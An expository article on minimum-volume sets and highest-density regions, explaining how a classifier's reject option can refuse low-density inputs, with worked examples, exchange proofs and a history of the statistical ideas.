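# Minimum-volume sets and the core of a distribution: deciding where a model should refuse to predict

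## What a rule for refusing to predict has to decide

A classifier is a program that takes an input, such as a photograph or a set of medical measurements, and returns one label from a fixed list. Its developers fit it to a collection of examples called the training data. A basic classifier labels every input it can process, including inputs that look nothing like those examples. A classifier that tells cats from dogs will label a photograph of an airplane "cat" or "dog" because those are its only labels.

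A reject option lets a model decline to predict on some inputs, which then go to a person or another system. One way to choose those inputs is to find the smallest region that holds a given share of the training distribution, say 95 percent, and refuse everything outside it. Statisticians call this region a minimum-volume set.

Any rule for refusing to predict can be written as a function r(x), the probability that the model refuses the input x. El-Yaniv and Nisenson (2010), in *On the Foundations of Adversarial Single-Class Classification*, call it the rejection function. The model always answers where r(x) is 0, always refuses where it is 1, and chooses at random where it is in between. If r takes only the values 0 and 1, which they call the "hard" setting, it divides the inputs into an accepted region and a rejection region. As far as they knew in 2010, earlier work on learning from a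 single class had considered only hard rules.

### Mass, density and the two error rates

Suppose a classifier reads a single number, a blood-test value. The laboratory has rescaled the values so that, for patients like those in the training data, they follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. This is the target distribution, P, which is the distribution of inputs that the developers trained the model for.

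The mass of a region is the probability that an input from P lands in it. The interval from −1.96 to 1.96 has mass 0.95, since 95 percent of patients have readings in that range.

A region's mass depends only on how many patients fall in it, so its size has to be measured separately. The reference measure, written μ, does this. It is usually length on a line, area in a plane, and volume in higher dimensions. For example, the interval from −1.96 to 1.96 has length 3.92.

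Density connects the two as mass per unit of reference measure. The density at x is the mass of a short interval around x divided by the interval's length, in the limit as the interval shrinks. In the blood-test example, the density is about 0.40 at 0 and about 0.004 at 3, so the interval from 0 to 0.1 catches roughly 4 percent of patients, while an interval of the same length starting at 3 catches about 0.04 percent. A density is not a probability and can exceed 1. If all readings were spread evenly over an interval of length 0.1, the density there would be 10. P does not always have a density. If a laboratory rounded its results and 3 percent of patients got exactly the same number, that single point would have positive mass but zero length, and the ratio of mass to length would grow without limit as the interval around it shrank.

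A refusal rule can make two kinds of error. It can reject an input that comes from P, or accept one that comes from a different distribution, called the outlier distribution Q. The false rejection rate is the share of inputs from P that the rule rejects, which equals the average of r(x) when x comes from P. The pass rate is the share of inputs from Q that the rule accepts, which equals 1 minus the average of r(x) when x comes from Q.

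Suppose the model refuses every reading below −1.96 or above 1.96, which gives it a false rejection rate of 5 percent. If a faulty machine prints numbers uniformly at random between −10 and 10, the model accepts 19.6 percent of them, because the accepted interval covers 3.92 of those 20 units.

El-Yaniv and Nisenson fix δ, the largest false rejection rate the designer will tolerate, and look for the lowest pass rate within that limit. Their model was a security system such as a biometric lock, where P represents the legitimate users, Q represents the intruders, and the owner accepts that some users will be locked out. Each new input comes from P with a probability the designer doesn't know, and from Q otherwise. This probability doesn't affect the choice of rule, because the pass rate is lowest when the false rejection rate reaches δ, whatever the mix. But it matters a good deal to whoever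 handles the refusals. If one blood test in a thousand comes from the faulty machine, then in every thousand tests the rule above refuses about 50 genuine patients and stops 0.8 faulty readings on average.

### Unfamiliar inputs and uncertain labels

A model can refuse to predict for two different reasons, and the standard survey of the field, *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2024), bases its taxonomy on them. In ambiguity rejection, the model refuses because the label is uncertain even though the input is familiar. In novelty rejection, it refuses because the input is unlike the training data. *Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don’t Know* (Ruggieri and Pugnana, 2025) keeps this division and ties each type to a different sort of uncertainty. Ambiguity rejection deals with randomness in the labels, which more data of the same kind will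 not remove, while novelty rejection deals with a lack of knowledge, which more data could fix. The paper's example of novelty rejection is a medical model that declines to predict for patients younger than any it was trained on.

Suppose the blood test distinguishes two equally common conditions. Readings cluster around −4 for patients with condition A and around 4 for patients with condition B, each with a standard deviation of 1, so the two clusters barely overlap. Logistic regression, the standard linear classifier, turns a weighted sum of the inputs into a probability. When it is fitted to ample data from this test, the odds it gives for B against A at reading x are e to the power 8x.

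For a patient with a reading of 0, midway between the clusters, the model gives the two labels even odds. For a patient with a reading of 20, far beyond cluster B, it puts the chance of error below one in 10^69. That is much more confidence than it gives a typical case of B at 4, even though 20 is sixteen standard deviations from that typical case. A linear classifier's confidence always rises with distance from the boundary, and its formula doesn't account for how far a reading is from the training data.

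Two rules that each refuse 5 percent of inputs can refuse different patients. The first rule refuses the inputs on which the classifier is least confident, which are readings between about −2.36 and 2.36. It refuses the patient at 0 but accepts the patient at 20. The second rule refuses the inputs of lowest density. It accepts only readings within 1.96 of either cluster's centre, so it refuses both patients.

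When the clusters are well separated, the midpoint is unfamiliar as well as ambiguous. Moving their centres to −1 and 1 isolates the ambiguity. The midpoint then has the highest density of any reading, but the two labels are still equally likely there. Even the best possible classifier errs on about 16 percent of cases across all patients. No measure of familiarity would flag a reading of 0, so only ambiguity rejection would refuse it.

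Guan and Tibshirani (2019), in *Prediction and outlier detection in classification problems*, give a two-dimensional example of the far-away case. They trained a logistic regression on two classes that it separated almost without error, then tested it on points from a very different distribution. The model assigned most of them to the first class with high confidence. When they instead drew a region around the densest 95 percent of each class, the test points fell outside both regions and the method abstained.

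ReLU networks, a very common type of neural network, share this defect with linear models, as Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*. Each unit in a ReLU network outputs zero for negative inputs and passes positive ones through unchanged, so the network divides the input space into finitely many flat-sided regions and is linear inside each. An input that moves outward along a straight line eventually enters a region it never leaves. From there on, each class's score changes at its own constant rate, so the gap between the top score and the rest grows without limit. The softmax function, which converts scores into probabilities, then pushes the top class towards certainty. This happens in almost every direction, and Hein and colleagues note that a reject option based on confidence will not catch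 these inputs. They also show that a classifier avoids the problem if its scores fade with distance from the training points, because it then drifts towards equal probabilities for all classes. A later paper, *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023), adds an extra class that comes to dominate the original ones far from the data, which in effect builds novelty rejection into the network.

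However, the theorem applies only when inputs can move outward without limit, so it does not apply directly to images, whose pixel values have a minimum and a maximum. For images, the evidence against softmax confidence is milder. In *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021) report that plain softmax confidence is fairly good at spotting unfamiliar images on the usual benchmarks. They measure the chance that a random outlier gets a more suspicious score than a random familiar input, which is 50 percent for guessing. Softmax confidence scores between 75 and 99 percent, and methods designed for the purpose typically add 1 to 5 points. Pearce and colleagues attribute its failures less to high confidence far from the training data than to overlap in the network's last layer, which represents some unfamiliar images in much the same way as familiar ones.

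Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) press that point much harder in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. A network trained only to separate cats from dogs need not learn the features that distinguish an airplane, so it may confidently label an airplane a cat. In one experiment, they trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. The dogs landed among the cats in the network's internal features, and a standard distance measure on those features told dogs from familiar images 54 percent of the time, barely better than guessing. Li, Lu and colleagues argue that the field treats uncertainty about the label as if it were uncertainty about where the input came from. The two-cluster picture probably overstates the importance of distance, at least for images, but it correctly shows that a classifier's confidence concerns only which of the available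 labels fits best. Whether the input belongs to P has to be assessed separately.

### Why samples from the target distribution do not settle the matter

The training data alone cannot supply that answer. With unlimited samples, one could learn P as exactly as one likes, but knowing P does not determine what lies outside it.

In the earlier example of the single bell curve, a budget of 5 percent means that the accepted region must hold 95 percent of the mass. Many regions do. The table lists four of them, with each one's length and its pass rate for two kinds of broken machine. One machine prints numbers spread evenly between −10 and 10, and the other has jammed and prints 0 for every patient.

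| Accepted readings | Length | Pass rate, random machine | Pass rate, jammed machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.96 to 1.96 | 3.92 | 20% | 100% |
| −1.75 to 2.33 | 4.08 | 20% | 100% |
| Everything above −1.645 | Unlimited | 58% | 100% |
| Everything except −0.063 to 0.063 | Unlimited | 99% | 0% |

All four rules refuse exactly 5 percent of genuine patients, so they have the same false rejection rate, which is the only error we can measure with samples from P. Only the last rule catches the jammed machine, though it seems perverse to refuse the most typical patients and accept a reading of 1,000. The best rule depends on Q, and samples from P carry no information about Q.

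Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) proved a theorem to this effect in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*. The baseline is a rule that ignores the input and refuses at random with probability 5 percent, so it refuses 5 percent of P and 5 percent of any Q. The theorem covers any test that computes a score from x and refuses according to that score. If the score gives some different inputs the same value, as nearly all scores do, there is some Q different from P on which the test does no better than the baseline, even if the test uses perfect knowledge of P.

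The construction is simple when the score is the density. The bell curve is symmetric, so readings of 1.3 and −1.3 have the same density. Suppose a third machine omits minus signs when it prints its readings. Its output is never below zero, so it clearly differs from P. But each reading has the same density as before, so the rule that refuses beyond 1.96 still refuses 5 percent of the output, as it does for working equipment. A different score would detect the missing minus signs but fail to detect some other change.

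Zhang and colleagues conclude that whoever designs a test has to specify which outliers it is meant to catch, and that comparing two tests without doing so means little. Refusal can still work. If the outliers fall only where P has no density, a rule that refuses exactly those places makes no errors of either kind.

Many regions contain 95 percent of the mass, so a designer who cannot name the outliers needs a second criterion to choose among them. Statisticians faced the same choice long before anyone applied it to classifiers. Deliu and Liseo (2024), in *Alternative Approaches for Computing Highest-Density Regions*, mention several candidates for a 95 percent interval, such as the one symmetric about the mean, the shortest one, or the one least likely to cover some given set. The first two coincide on a symmetric curve with a single peak, which is perhaps why the choice is easy to overlook.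 With two peaks they differ. For the clusters at −4 and 4, an interval that cuts off 2.5 percent of patients at each end runs from about −5.6 to 5.6, a length of 11.3, and accepts the empty middle, including the reading of 0. The smallest region with the same mass is two separate pieces, one around each cluster, with a total length of 7.8.

Smallest size is one candidate for the second criterion. Scott and Nowak (2006), in *Learning Minimum Volume Sets*, describe the resulting sets as summaries of where the mass of P is most concentrated. Steinwart, Hush and Scovel (2005), in *A Classification Framework for Anomaly Detection*, describe anomalies as inputs that are "not concentrated", which leads them to refuse where the density is low. This description suits the random machine but not the jammed machine, whose output is extremely concentrated. El-Yaniv and Nisenson observed that most work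 on the subject had assumed low-density rejection and studied how to carry it out with a finite sample. They asked what the best rule would be if the designer knew P exactly, and found that a substantial problem remained.

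## The smallest region that holds a given share of the data

Fix a mass level α, the share of the target distribution P that the accepted region must hold. A designer who will tolerate refusing a share δ of familiar inputs sets α to 1 − δ. The minimum-volume set is then

G*(α) = argmin { μ(G) : P(G) ≥ α },

which means that among all regions G with mass at least α, we take one whose size μ(G) is least. The competition is open to intervals, scattered pieces, shapes with holes and anything else that has a well-defined mass and size. The constraint reads "at least α" because some distributions have no region that holds exactly α.

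That is an enormous collection to search, but when P has a density f with respect to μ, the answer takes a simple form. According to a lemma in Scott and Nowak, there is a threshold γ such that every minimum-volume set satisfies

{f > γ} ⊂ G*(α) ⊂ {f ≥ γ},

up to null sets, which are sets of size zero such as single points. The smallest region therefore contains every input whose density is above γ and no input whose density is below it. The only freedom left concerns inputs whose density is exactly γ. Scott and Nowak omit the proof and point to Nuñez Garcia, Kutalik and colleagues, in *Level sets and minimum volume sets of probability density functions*, who proved that density level sets are minimum-volume sets and worked out when the converse holds.

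### Proof by exchange

If we draw many inputs from P and compute the density f at each, the threshold γ for α = 0.95 is the 5th percentile of those densities. More exactly, γ is the largest t for which the set {f ≥ t} holds mass at least α, so {f ≥ γ} holds at least α and {f > γ} holds at most α.

Suppose that G is a minimum-volume set and that B, the part of {f > γ} outside G, has positive size. Let m be the mass of B. Since {f > γ} has mass at most α and G has mass at least α, the part of G where the density is γ or less must have mass at least m. Let A be a piece of that part with mass exactly m. Mass is density times size, so A has size at least m/γ, while B, where the density is higher, has size less than m/γ. Replacing A with B leaves the mass of G unchanged but makes G smaller, which contradicts the assumption that G has minimum volume.

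The other inclusion works the same way. Suppose the density is below γ on part of G, and let A be all of that part, with mass m. If A has no mass, or if G holds more than α, trimming A gives a smaller region that still qualifies. So G holds exactly α, and the part of G outside A holds α − m. That part lies in {f ≥ γ}, which holds at least α, so {f ≥ γ} has mass of at least m outside G. Let B be a piece of that remainder with mass m. The size of B is at most m/γ and the size of A is more than m/γ, so replacing A with B again gives a smaller region with the same mass.

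Both halves require a subset with a prescribed mass, which always exists when no single point has positive mass.

### Four examples

The standard exponential distribution, a common model for waiting times, has density e^(−x) for x ≥ 0. The density at a randomly drawn point is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, so its 5th percentile is 0.05. The smallest region with 95 percent of the mass is therefore the interval [0, 3.00], where e^(−x) is at least 0.05. For an exponential with rate λ, *Formal Definitions of Conservative PDFs* (Lubold and Taylor, 2019) gives the smallest region with a share α of the mass as [0, −log(1 − α)/λ].

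The more familiar equal-tailed interval drops 2.5 percent of the mass at each end and runs from 0.025 to 3.69, a length of 3.66. Replacing the slice from 3.00 to 3.69 with the slice from 0 to 0.025 turns it into the smallest region. Both slices hold 2.5 percent of the mass, but the first has a length of 0.69 and the second 0.025, so the exchange shortens the interval by about 0.67. A model that refused to predict outside the equal-tailed interval would refuse the shortest waiting times, where the density is highest.

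For a standard Gaussian in two dimensions, the density depends only on the distance from the centre and falls as that distance grows, so the smallest region that holds a given share of the data is a disc. The chance that a point lies farther than r from the centre is e^(−r²/2), so the disc that holds 95 percent has a radius of 2.45. Its area is 18.8, against 20.0 for the centred square that holds the same share. A disc of radius 1.96, the one-dimensional cut-off, holds only 85 percent. If the coordinates have different spreads or are correlated, the disc becomes an ellipse.

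A mixture of two clusters can produce a region in two pieces, as the equal clusters at −4 and 4 did earlier. When the clusters are unequal, the refusals can fall mostly on the rare group, because the constraint applies only to total mass. Suppose that 90 percent of patients have condition A, with readings around −4, and 10 percent have condition B, with readings around 4, each with a standard deviation of 1. At α = 0.95, the smallest region contains readings within 2.32 of −4 and within 1.00 of 4. The density is 0.024 at all four edges, as the theorem requires. The rule refuses 2 percent of patients with A and 32 percent of patients with B. If the rule may refuse 15 percent of all patients, the density threshold rises above the smaller cluster's peak, and the rule refuses practically everyone with B. Guan and Tibshirani's method avoids this imbalance by taking the densest 95 percent of each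 class separately.

For the uniform distribution on the interval from 0 to 1, the density is 1 everywhere, and every region of total length 0.95 inside the interval is a minimum-volume set. Lubold and Taylor list the intervals from t to t + 0.95, but a region with many small gaps also qualifies if its total length is 0.95. The theorem still holds, but it barely narrows the choice, because the smallest region only has to contain {f > 1}, which is empty, and lie within {f ≥ 1}, which is the whole interval.

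Flat stretches like this one are the only source of non-uniqueness when P has a density and μ is ordinary length, area or volume. *Mass Volume Curves and Anomaly Ranking* (2017) gives two standard conditions, a bounded density and no flat parts, under which the minimum-volume set is unique up to null sets and holds exactly α. Uniqueness requires less than this. In Scott and Nowak's version, it is enough that the inputs with density exactly γ have total size zero, so the set is still unique if the density has a plateau at another height.

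Histograms and tree-based density estimates consist entirely of plateaus, so the mass above a threshold changes in jumps as the threshold moves, and there may be no threshold that gives exactly 95 percent. *Coverage and shape of conformal highest-density sets* (2026) studies prediction regions built from estimated densities, and its bound on the coverage error needs a term for the largest jump near the threshold.

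### Fixing the mass or fixing the density

A designer could choose the density threshold directly instead of α. For a given P and μ, the two approaches give the same family of regions, except where the density has plateaus. As α rises, the regions can be chosen so that each contains the one before. Lubold and Taylor compare the regions' boundaries to the contour lines of a map.

The approaches differ in what the designer must know in advance. Scott and Nowak favour fixing the mass, since the density is usually unknown and most people find it easier to judge whether refusing one genuine patient in twenty is acceptable than whether 0.02 is a sensible density threshold.

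Their other argument concerns units. In the blood-test example, the region from −1.96 to 1.96 contains exactly the readings with a density of at least 0.058. If the laboratory reports results in units ten times smaller, every length becomes ten times larger and every density ten times lower, so the highest density is 0.040. A rule that still accepts only densities of 0.058 or more now refuses every patient. The minimum-volume set contains the same patients as before, because multiplying the size of every region by the same number doesn't change which is smallest. A fixed density threshold has the same problem when μ is a uniform distribution over a box drawn around the data, since doubling the volume of the box doubles every density without any change in the data. A nonlinear change of scale, such as taking logarithms, can change the minimum-volume set too.

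A drawback of fixing the mass is that the model must refuse some inputs even when P has no unusual ones. On the uniform distribution, a model that uses a 95 percent region refuses 5 percent of inputs, although they are exactly as typical as the rest. With a density threshold of 0.5, it would refuse none.

The threshold γ also determines how much the region must grow to hold more mass. If V(α) is the size of the smallest region with mass α, then in regular cases the slope of V at α is 1/γ, a fact Polonik (1997) uses in *Minimum volume sets and generalized quantile processes*. For the standard exponential, V(α) is −log(1 − α), which is 3.00 at 95 percent, 4.61 at 99 percent and 6.91 at 99.9 percent. At 95 percent the threshold is 0.05 and the slope is 20, so accepting another tenth of a percentage point of mass adds about 0.02 to the length. At 99 percent it adds about 0.1. Each further equal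 reduction in false rejections therefore adds a larger low-density region where outliers would be accepted.

### The support, atoms and missing minima

At α = 1 the region must hold all the mass, and the smallest such region is the support, the set where the density is positive. For a uniform distribution the support is the interval itself, so the rule refuses everything outside it and makes no false rejections. A normal distribution has positive density everywhere, so the rule refuses nothing at α = 1, but lowering α to 0.999 shrinks the accepted region to readings within 3.29 standard deviations of the mean. When the support is infinitely large, it is no longer the only region of minimum size. For the exponential distribution, the half-line from 0 upward and the whole line both hold all the mass and are both infinitely long, so choosing the support is a convention.

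A point with positive mass is called an atom. Suppose the blood analyser records 50 whenever a sample is too thick to read, and 3 percent of the training readings are such codes, while the other 97 percent follow the standard normal curve. Including the point 50 adds 0.03 to the region's mass and nothing to its length, so the smallest region includes it and needs only another 92 percent of the data from the curve, which lies between −1.95 and 1.95. The model then accepts a reading of exactly 50, which is an error code, and refuses 49.9. O'Neill (2022), in *Computing highest density regions for continuous univariate distributions with known probability functions*, states the general rule that for such mixed distributions the smallest region always includes the discrete points before any interval.

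If P consists entirely of atoms, length is useless as a measure of size, because finitely many points have no length. The natural μ then counts points, and the density of P is the probability of each point. But the theorem can still fail. Take three possible inputs with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and set α = 0.6. No single input holds 0.6, so a smallest region has two inputs. The pair with probabilities 0.5 and 0.3 qualifies because it holds 0.8, and the pair with probabilities 0.5 and 0.2 qualifies because it holds 0.7. The second pair includes the least likely input but omits a likelier one, so no density threshold produces it. Scott and Nowak's lemma assumes only that P has a density with respect to μ, which is true here, so the lemma needs a further condition such as the absence of atoms. Later in the paper, they assume that a minimum-volume set exists and holds exactly α at every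 mass level α, which rules out this example.

Atoms also matter in practice, because a training sample of 1,000 readings, treated as a distribution, consists of up to 1,000 atoms. The smallest region that holds 95 percent of the sample is a set of at most 950 isolated points with total length zero. A model that accepted only these points would refuse practically every new patient. To learn a useful region from data, a designer must restrict the search to a class of reasonable shapes, such as intervals or ellipses.

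A restricted class of sets may have no smallest member that holds the required share of the data. Let P give probability one half to each of the points 0 and 1, and allow only open intervals, which exclude their endpoints. At α = 1 the interval must contain both points, so it must be longer than 1, but its length can be arbitrarily close to 1. When no member of the class attains the minimum on the sample, Scott and Nowak accept one whose size is within an arbitrarily small margin of the limit, which leaves their guarantees almost unchanged.

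### From shortest intervals to highest density regions

*Mass Volume Curves and Anomaly Ranking* credits Einmahl and Mason's work of 1992 and Polonik's paper of 1997 with introducing minimum-volume sets. Polonik's own account starts earlier, with Lientz, who in 1970 studied the shortest interval that holds a given mass and contains a given point. Two years later, Andrews and colleagues estimated the centre of a distribution by averaging the data inside a shortest interval. They called this estimate the "shorth", and it was useful because a few wild readings would fall outside the interval and not distort the average. Sager extended the idea to convex sets in the plane in the late 1970s, and Rousseeuw used smallest ellipsoids in the 1980s to estimate both centre and spread. These statisticians mostly wanted a robust summary of the bulk of the data, rather than a way to decide whether to refuse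 a future input.

A parallel line of work started from a density threshold. For many continuous distributions, the smallest region with a given mass consists of all points above some minimum density, a result O'Neill traces to Box and Tiao's 1973 textbook on Bayesian statistics. *Nonparametric estimation of directional highest density regions* (2020) gives the two criteria behind the name "highest density region": the region should have the smallest possible volume, and every point inside should be at least as dense as every point outside. The exchange argument shows why these two criteria usually agree.

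Hyndman gave the term "highest density region" its standard definition in 1996. Scrucca's *Highest Density Region (HDR) Levels* restates it as the region {f ≥ γ}, with γ defined as in the proof above. If the density has a plateau at height γ, this region can be larger than the minimum-volume set. For the uniform distribution at 95 percent, for example, Hyndman's region is the entire interval, which holds 100 percent. Unlike the minimum-volume set, however, it is always unique.

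Hyndman's main contribution was a way to compute and draw such regions for almost any distribution. One of his methods, the density quantile approach, is the sampling recipe for γ given earlier. It replaces a search over regions, in any number of dimensions, with calculating a percentile of a single list of numbers. Software can still get the region badly wrong. O'Neill compared four packages on a U-shaped distribution with nearly all its mass concentrated near 0 and 1. One general-purpose package, working from a million simulated values, returned roughly the complement of the correct region, so a region meant to hold 90 percent of the mass held about 10 percent.

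### Excess mass and generalized quantiles

Choosing a density threshold t in advance leads to a different optimisation problem. The excess mass of a region G at level t is

P(G) − tμ(G),

its mass minus a charge of t for each unit of size. This equals the integral of f − t over G. The integrand is positive where the density exceeds t and negative where it falls short, so the best region gathers up all the positive part and avoids the negative part. That region is {f ≥ t}, with points of density exactly t making no difference.

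The calculation gives a second proof that level sets are minimum-volume sets. Let L be {f ≥ t} and let G be any region with at least as much mass. Excess mass is mass minus t times volume, and G has no more of it than L does, so G must have at least as much volume as L. Unlike the exchange argument, this proof doesn't require cutting out a piece of prescribed mass, so it works even when μ has atoms. For the standard exponential at t = 0.05, the interval [0, 3.00] has an excess mass of 0.80, and the equal-tailed interval with the same mass has 0.77.

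Müller (1992), in *The Excess Mass Approach in Statistics*, traces the idea of excess mass to a problem about treatment effects. An experimenter has one sample measured before treatment and another measured after, but cannot measure the same object twice, perhaps because the measurement destroys it. If treatment never lowers a value, the smallest share of the population that must have benefited is the mass by which the "after" distribution exceeds the "before" distribution, added up wherever it is higher. Replacing the "before" distribution with t times ordinary length gives the excess mass of a single distribution.

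Müller used excess mass to count modes, the separate peaks of a distribution. Hartigan had defined clusters in 1975 as the connected pieces of a density level set, and his 1987 work on convex sets in the plane is part of the same line of research. Sawitzki, in *The excess mass approach and the analysis of multi-modality*, explains that a peak's height is a poor guide to its importance because isolated spots of very high density may contain hardly any mass. Excess mass measures a peak by how much probability it holds above the reference level. Müller and Sawitzki (1991), in *Excess mass estimates and tests for multimodality*, developed this into a method that compares the data with multiples of a uniform distribution. Müller applied it to the lengths of 107 eruptions of the Old Faithful geyser. At the most favourable level, two intervals captured 0.167 more excess mass than one. This difference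 was above the 99th percentile for uniform data. A third interval added at most 0.057.

The excess mass method starts from a known density threshold t, and the minimum volume method starts from a known mass α. Berthet and Einmahl (2020), in *Cube root weak convergence of empirical estimators of a density level set*, add a third method, which starts from a known volume and maximises mass. They compare the three on the same data, with each method given the true value it needs to estimate the same convex level set. If P were known exactly, all three would find that set. With a sample, the minimum volume and maximum mass estimates become indistinguishable as the data accumulate, but the excess mass estimate fluctuates differently.

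Einmahl and Mason (1992), in *Generalized Quantile Processes*, defined quantiles through a class of sets, which makes minimum volume a special case. An ordinary quantile is a number with a given share of the distribution below it, so it depends on an ordering that points in the plane lack. In Polonik's restatement of the general definition, one chooses a class of sets and a function that gives each set a number, then finds the smallest number among the sets that hold at least mass α. If the sets are the half-lines up to t and the number is t, the result is the ordinary quantile. If the number is length, area or volume, the result is V(α), restricted to the chosen class. Einmahl and Mason proved limit theorems for how the sample version of this quantity fluctuates around the true one.

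A refusal rule needs the location of the smallest region, not only its size. Polonik gave conditions under which the smallest set in the class, computed from a sample, converges to the true minimum-volume set, along with rates of convergence. The rates require the class to contain the level sets of the density, so choosing a class means making an assumption about the shape of P. Polonik also made this assumption testable. For the two equal clusters at −4 and 4, a pair of intervals can hold 95 percent of the mass in much less total length than any single interval. A large difference in length in a sample is evidence that the class of single intervals is too narrow.

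## The core of a distribution at a given mass level

A minimum-volume set is the region where the model predicts. El-Yaniv and Nisenson also define the part of the data on which the model refuses to predict, which they call a "core low density set". They assume that P has a density p with respect to ordinary volume, so a region with no volume has no mass.

The definition has two steps. First, a set b inside the support of P is a minimum-volume set of measure 1 − δ if P(b) = 1 − δ and no other set with exactly that mass has a smaller volume. Second, a set m is a core low density set if it has mass δ and doesn't overlap with at least one such b. The collection of all these sets is

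core_δ(P) = { m : P(m) = δ, and m ∩ b = ∅ for some minimum-volume set b with P(b) = 1 − δ }.

For the blood test with a single bell curve and δ = 0.05, b is the interval from −1.96 to 1.96, and m consists of the readings outside that interval.

The first step requires a mass of exactly 1 − δ, while Scott and Nowak require a mass of at least α. When P has a density, the two conditions give the same smallest regions, because a smallest region then holds exactly the required mass. Such a region also always exists, so core_δ(P) is never empty for δ between 0 and 1.

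### Two opposite uses of the word

In this definition, the core is the sparse part of the distribution, which the model refuses. Elsewhere in novelty detection, "core" usually means the dense part, which a model should accept. For example, *Novelty and Outlier Detection*, a guide from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, describes the goal of outlier detection as separating "a core of regular observations" from the polluting ones.

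For the bell curve, core_0.05(P) contains the 5 percent of patients with the most extreme readings. The subscript makes it easier to mistake this set for the most typical 5 percent, whose readings lie between −0.063 and 0.063. A developer who programmed a model to answer only on the core would make it refuse 95 percent of patients, including all the ordinary ones.

### Why core_δ(P) is a family of sets

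Some members of the family differ only trivially. El-Yaniv and Nisenson prove that if m′ belongs to core_δ(P), so does any set m that differs from m′ by a set of zero volume. The mass of m is still δ because zero volume means zero mass. m might overlap the minimum-volume set b, but only in a set of zero volume. Removing those points from b changes neither its mass nor its volume, so b is still a smallest region, and it no longer overlaps m. It therefore doesn't matter whether a reading of exactly 1.96 counts as part of the core.

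Members can also differ by a large volume where P has zero density, because the definition restricts b to the support but does not restrict m in this way. For waiting times with a standard exponential distribution, the set of times above 3.00 belongs to core_0.05(P), and so does its union with the negative numbers.

Inside the support, members differ only if the density has a plateau at the threshold γ. Scott and Nowak's lemma places every minimum-volume set between {p > γ} and {p ≥ γ}. Taking complements gives, for the part of m inside the support,

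{0 < p < γ} ⊂ m ⊂ {p ≤ γ},

up to sets of zero volume. If the inputs with density exactly γ have no volume, all members of the family agree inside the support, and it is safe to speak of "the" core. If they have positive volume, the core may contain only some of them, and the definition leaves open which ones.

### The exchange inequality

Take a piece j of the core, and a piece k of the support that lies outside the core and has the same mass. Then

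μ(j) ≥ μ(k).

El-Yaniv and Nisenson use this inequality in their proof that refusing the core is the best deterministic rule against certain adversaries.

It uses the same swap as the proof by exchange. Since b and m together hold all the mass, k lies in b except for a part of zero volume. Replacing k with j leaves the mass of b unchanged, so it cannot reduce the volume of b.

Given the threshold γ, a piece of mass q has volume at least q/γ if it lies in the core, and at most q/γ if it lies in the support outside it. In the exponential example γ is 0.05, so a piece holding 1 percent of the waiting times has length at least 0.2 inside the core and at most 0.2 outside it. The shortest such piece in the core runs from 3.00 to 3.22, and the longest interval of that mass outside it runs from 2.81 to 3.00.

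The converse also holds. Suppose m has mass δ and satisfies the inequality for every pair of pieces with equal mass. Let b be the rest of the support, and let b′ be any other region in the support with mass 1 − δ. The part of b′ outside b lies in m and has the same mass as the part of b outside b′, so by the inequality it has at least as much volume. Therefore b′ has at least as much volume as b, so b is a minimum-volume set and m is a core.

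### From the core to the rejection region

The core need not include every input that the model should refuse. It has to hold mass δ, and inputs that never occur under P contribute nothing to that total. El-Yaniv and Nisenson therefore add them in a separate step. For any set m they define

l_P(m) = m ∪ { x : p(x) = 0 },

and when m is a core, they call l_P(m) a low density set. Their low-density rejection function refuses every input in this set and accepts every other input.

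Adding inputs with zero probability under P to the rejected set leaves the false rejection rate at δ. El-Yaniv and Nisenson compare the designer to an investor with a budget of δ. Buying asset i means refusing input i, and the price is that input's probability, p_i. Inputs that P never produces are free, so the investor should take all of them.

The model then accepts the part of the support outside m. This is the minimum-volume set b, up to a set of zero volume, because anything left over would have positive density but no mass. The complement of b would therefore work equally well as the rejection region. Defining the core first separates the refusals that use up the budget from those that use none of it. It also removes some of the ambiguity in the family, since two cores that differ only where p is zero give the same rejection region.

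### Three cases at δ = 0.05

| Target distribution | Accepted region | Core, inside the support | Added where p = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard exponential | 0 to 3.00 | Above 3.00 | Below 0 |
| Equal clusters at −4 and 4, standard deviation 1 | −5.96 to −2.04 and 2.04 to 5.96 | Below −5.96, −2.04 to 2.04, and above 5.96 | Nothing |
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | What remains of the interval | Any part of the interval with total length 0.05 | Below 0 and above 1 |

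In the exponential case, a model that refused only times above 3.00 would accept a waiting time of −7. The added step prevents this. The equal-tailed rule also refuses 5 percent of the data, but the refused region is not a core, because the refused slice next to 0 is far shorter than an accepted slice of equal mass. O'Neill shows that for any steadily decreasing density, the smallest region starts at the lower end of the support, so the core is the upper tail. For a steadily increasing density, the core is the lower tail.

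With two clusters, the gap between them holds 2.5 percent of patients, which is half the budget. A reading of 0 is the midpoint of the data but has the same density as a reading of 7.82, on the outer edge. When P was a single bell curve, the model missed the jammed machine that prints 0 for every patient. Here the machine's output falls in the gap, so the model refuses all of it. Outliers may therefore be tightly concentrated. As scikit-learn's guide notes, novelties can form a dense cluster as long as it lies where the training data are sparse.

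The core sometimes includes the gap. If the cluster centres move to −2 and 2, the density at 0 rises to 0.054, and about 5.3 percent of patients have readings in the outer tails where the density is lower than that. At δ = 0.05 the tails use up the whole budget, so the core excludes only readings more than 3.64 from 0. At δ = 0.10 it excludes readings more than 3.53 from 0 and a narrow strip from −0.32 to 0.32. Whether the model refuses the midpoint therefore depends on the budget as well as the shape of the data.

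In the uniform case, the core could be the first twentieth of the interval, the middle twentieth, or a thousand short segments scattered across it with the same total length. Every point of the interval belongs to some core but none belongs to all of them, so whether an input is in the core depends on which core the designer chooses. The exchange inequality holds with equality because sets of equal mass have equal length.

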